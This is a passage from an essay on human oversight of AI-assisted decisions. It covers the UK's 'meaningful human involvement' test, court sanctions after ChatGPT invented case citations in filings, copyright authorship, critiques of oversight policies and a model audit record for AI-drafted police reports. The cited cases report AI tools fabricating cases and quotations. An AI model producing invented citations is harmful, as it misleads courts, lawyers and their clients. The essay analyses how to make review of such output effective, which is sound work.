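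The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't specify how much time or expertise makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can add detail through regulations.

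In other respects, the UK law is more permissive than the EU's. Organisations can automate most significant decisions as long as they tell people, let them contest the result and give them access to a human. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The test of involvement therefore often determines which safeguards someone gets rather than whether the organisation may automate the decision.

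A reviewer who considers an application and agrees with the software is involved in the decision even if she changes nothing, while one who only softens the wording of the decision letter probably isn't. A recruiter who works from an AI-generated shortlist is a harder case, because she may be meaningfully involved in choosing from the list but not in rejecting the applicants left off it.

### What a lawyer's signature already means

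US federal courts could apply an existing rule to AI-drafted legal briefs. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have checked its legal arguments through "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and that the arguments have support.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several cases. A colleague signed the filing without looking them up. Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, partly because they kept defending the cases after the other side and the court questioned them. He also wrote that there was nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. The colleague's trust in the lawyer who did the research did not excuse signing the filing without checking the cases.

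The English High Court reached a similar conclusion in June 2025 in *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. A solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred him to his regulator.

*Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, is the most useful case for anyone designing a review process. The lawyer said he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and then run the result through other AI tools to look for errors. He hadn't read the final version before filing it. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000 and said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. A person has to review the final version, not only an earlier one, even when AI is used to polish human work, which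 the EU's draft guidance treats as comparatively low-risk.

These cases show what a signature commits a lawyer to, but not how well the threat of sanctions works. Judges see only the failures that somebody caught, and an invented case is unusually easy to catch. A real case that doesn't quite support the argument is much more likely to go unnoticed. Rule 11 also doesn't protect a client whose lawyer adopts the AI's choice between two sound arguments without considering which one suits the client.

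### Why copyright is a different test

Copyright law also has to establish what a person contributed to AI-assisted work. In its January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright requires a human to have determined enough of the work's expression, such as its words or images. With current tools, prompts alone generally don't provide enough control. A person can own the copyright in her own text that remains visible in the result, in her creative changes to AI output, and in her creative arrangement of AI material. Choosing one finished output from several doesn't make her its author.

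Later court rulings haven't settled how much a person must contribute to an AI-assisted work for it to be copyrighted. In March 2025, a federal appeals court in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* confirmed that US copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of an image, so the appeals court didn't have to decide how much human input is enough. Jason Allen's 2024 lawsuit raises that question more directly. He sued after the Copyright Office refused to register the whole of an image he had made with at least 624 prompts and some editing.

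Comparing the draft with the final text makes sense for copyright, because the law protects expression. Oversight, however, depends on who could have changed the outcome. A doctor who discards the AI's reply and phones the patient has made the important decision without writing anything copyrightable. A bank employee who rewrites a refusal letter in her own style may own the new wording, even though she had no power to approve the loan. Whether someone can show authorship is therefore weak evidence of whether they exercised oversight.

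### Whether oversight rules can do harm

In his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies give a false sense of security, make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, and let agencies and vendors blame the employee who approved the result. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, economist Johannes Walter complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

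Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

The experiments on missed errors strongly support the first part of his argument. It is harder to show that oversight rules make bad systems more acceptable, because that requires knowing what agencies would have bought without the rules. California's law could make such systems more or less acceptable. A police chief may find it easier to defend buying the software when every report carries a signature, but the stored first drafts give critics a way to check whether the signatures mean much.

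The main reply to Green is that accountability still needs a named person. If the police report in a robbery case describes a push, the defendant's lawyer can ask the officer who signed it whether he saw one. The lawyer can't put a language model on the stand, and the model has no licence or job to lose. Without a signature, the defendant might have to argue with the police department and the software company about which of them was responsible for that description.

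That reply justifies having a signature, but not putting all the responsibility on the person who signs. A department could name both the officer responsible for the report and a senior official responsible for choosing the software and testing the reviewers. If the department's own tests showed that officers miss half the errors of a certain kind, and it changed nothing afterward, it would be unfair to discipline one officer for missing such an error. The EU's rule on published text is weaker because the party with editorial responsibility can be a company, and no individual has to be named.

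### A model record

No current law requires all of the following entries, but an organisation could keep them for the few decisions in a draft that matter most. They continue the invented case of the stolen jacket.

| Item | Example entry | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | "The suspect pushed the worker." | What the AI proposed before anyone edited it | What the officer would have written without it |
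| Changes | The officer's account changed this to "The worker said he pushed past her" at 21:14 | Which words changed, when, and under whose login | Whether the officer considered the sentences he left alone |
| Reasons | "Those were her words. I didn't see any contact." | What explanation the officer gave at the time | Whether that was what actually persuaded him |
| Sources checked | Body-camera audio, 03:10 to 03:40; shop video not yet seen | Which evidence he opened, so that someone else can repeat the check | How carefully he listened |
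| Time spent | Draft open for 11 minutes | That he can't have read it properly, if the time is very short | That he was paying attention, if the time is long |
| Alternatives considered | A deliberate push, accidental contact or no contact | That he knew there was a choice to make | That he weighed the options fairly or thought of them all |

The software should record the draft, the changes and the times automatically, because people forget and some have a reason to alter the record afterwards. It should also keep every later version the AI produces, with the instructions that led to it, because otherwise the AI's second draft will look like the officer's work.

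The officer has to write the reasons himself. If the AI writes them, the record will contain a fluent justification for whatever the AI drafted and prove nothing about the officer. The analysts in Anthropic's trial often repeated the agent's arguments in their own explanations, so even reasons that a person typed deserve some caution. Specific reasons are more valuable. The shop's video might contradict "I didn't see any contact", whereas "I reviewed this section and found it accurate" could appear on any report.

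The alternatives are much more useful if he writes them down before opening the draft. A two-sentence note, such as "She says he pushed past her. I arrived afterwards", is the closest available evidence of what he would have written on his own. If he adds it later, it shows only that he could think of alternatives after the AI had described a push.

The times are better used to pick out reports to examine than to set targets. For example, a supervisor could examine a 900-word narrative that someone signed after 20 seconds. Supervisors will be tempted to set targets, but if they demand ten minutes for each report, officers will leave reports open for ten minutes.

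Every item in the record can be honest and the report still wrong, so someone else should regularly compare a sample of signed reports with the recordings. In the jacket case, the reviewer would play 30 seconds of audio, watch the shop's video and decide whether the sentence about the push is fair. The department should also file the results of its seeded-error tests with the record, because nothing else in it measures how often reviewers catch mistakes. Officers don't need to record their reasons for minor wording changes, such as "utilised" to "used".
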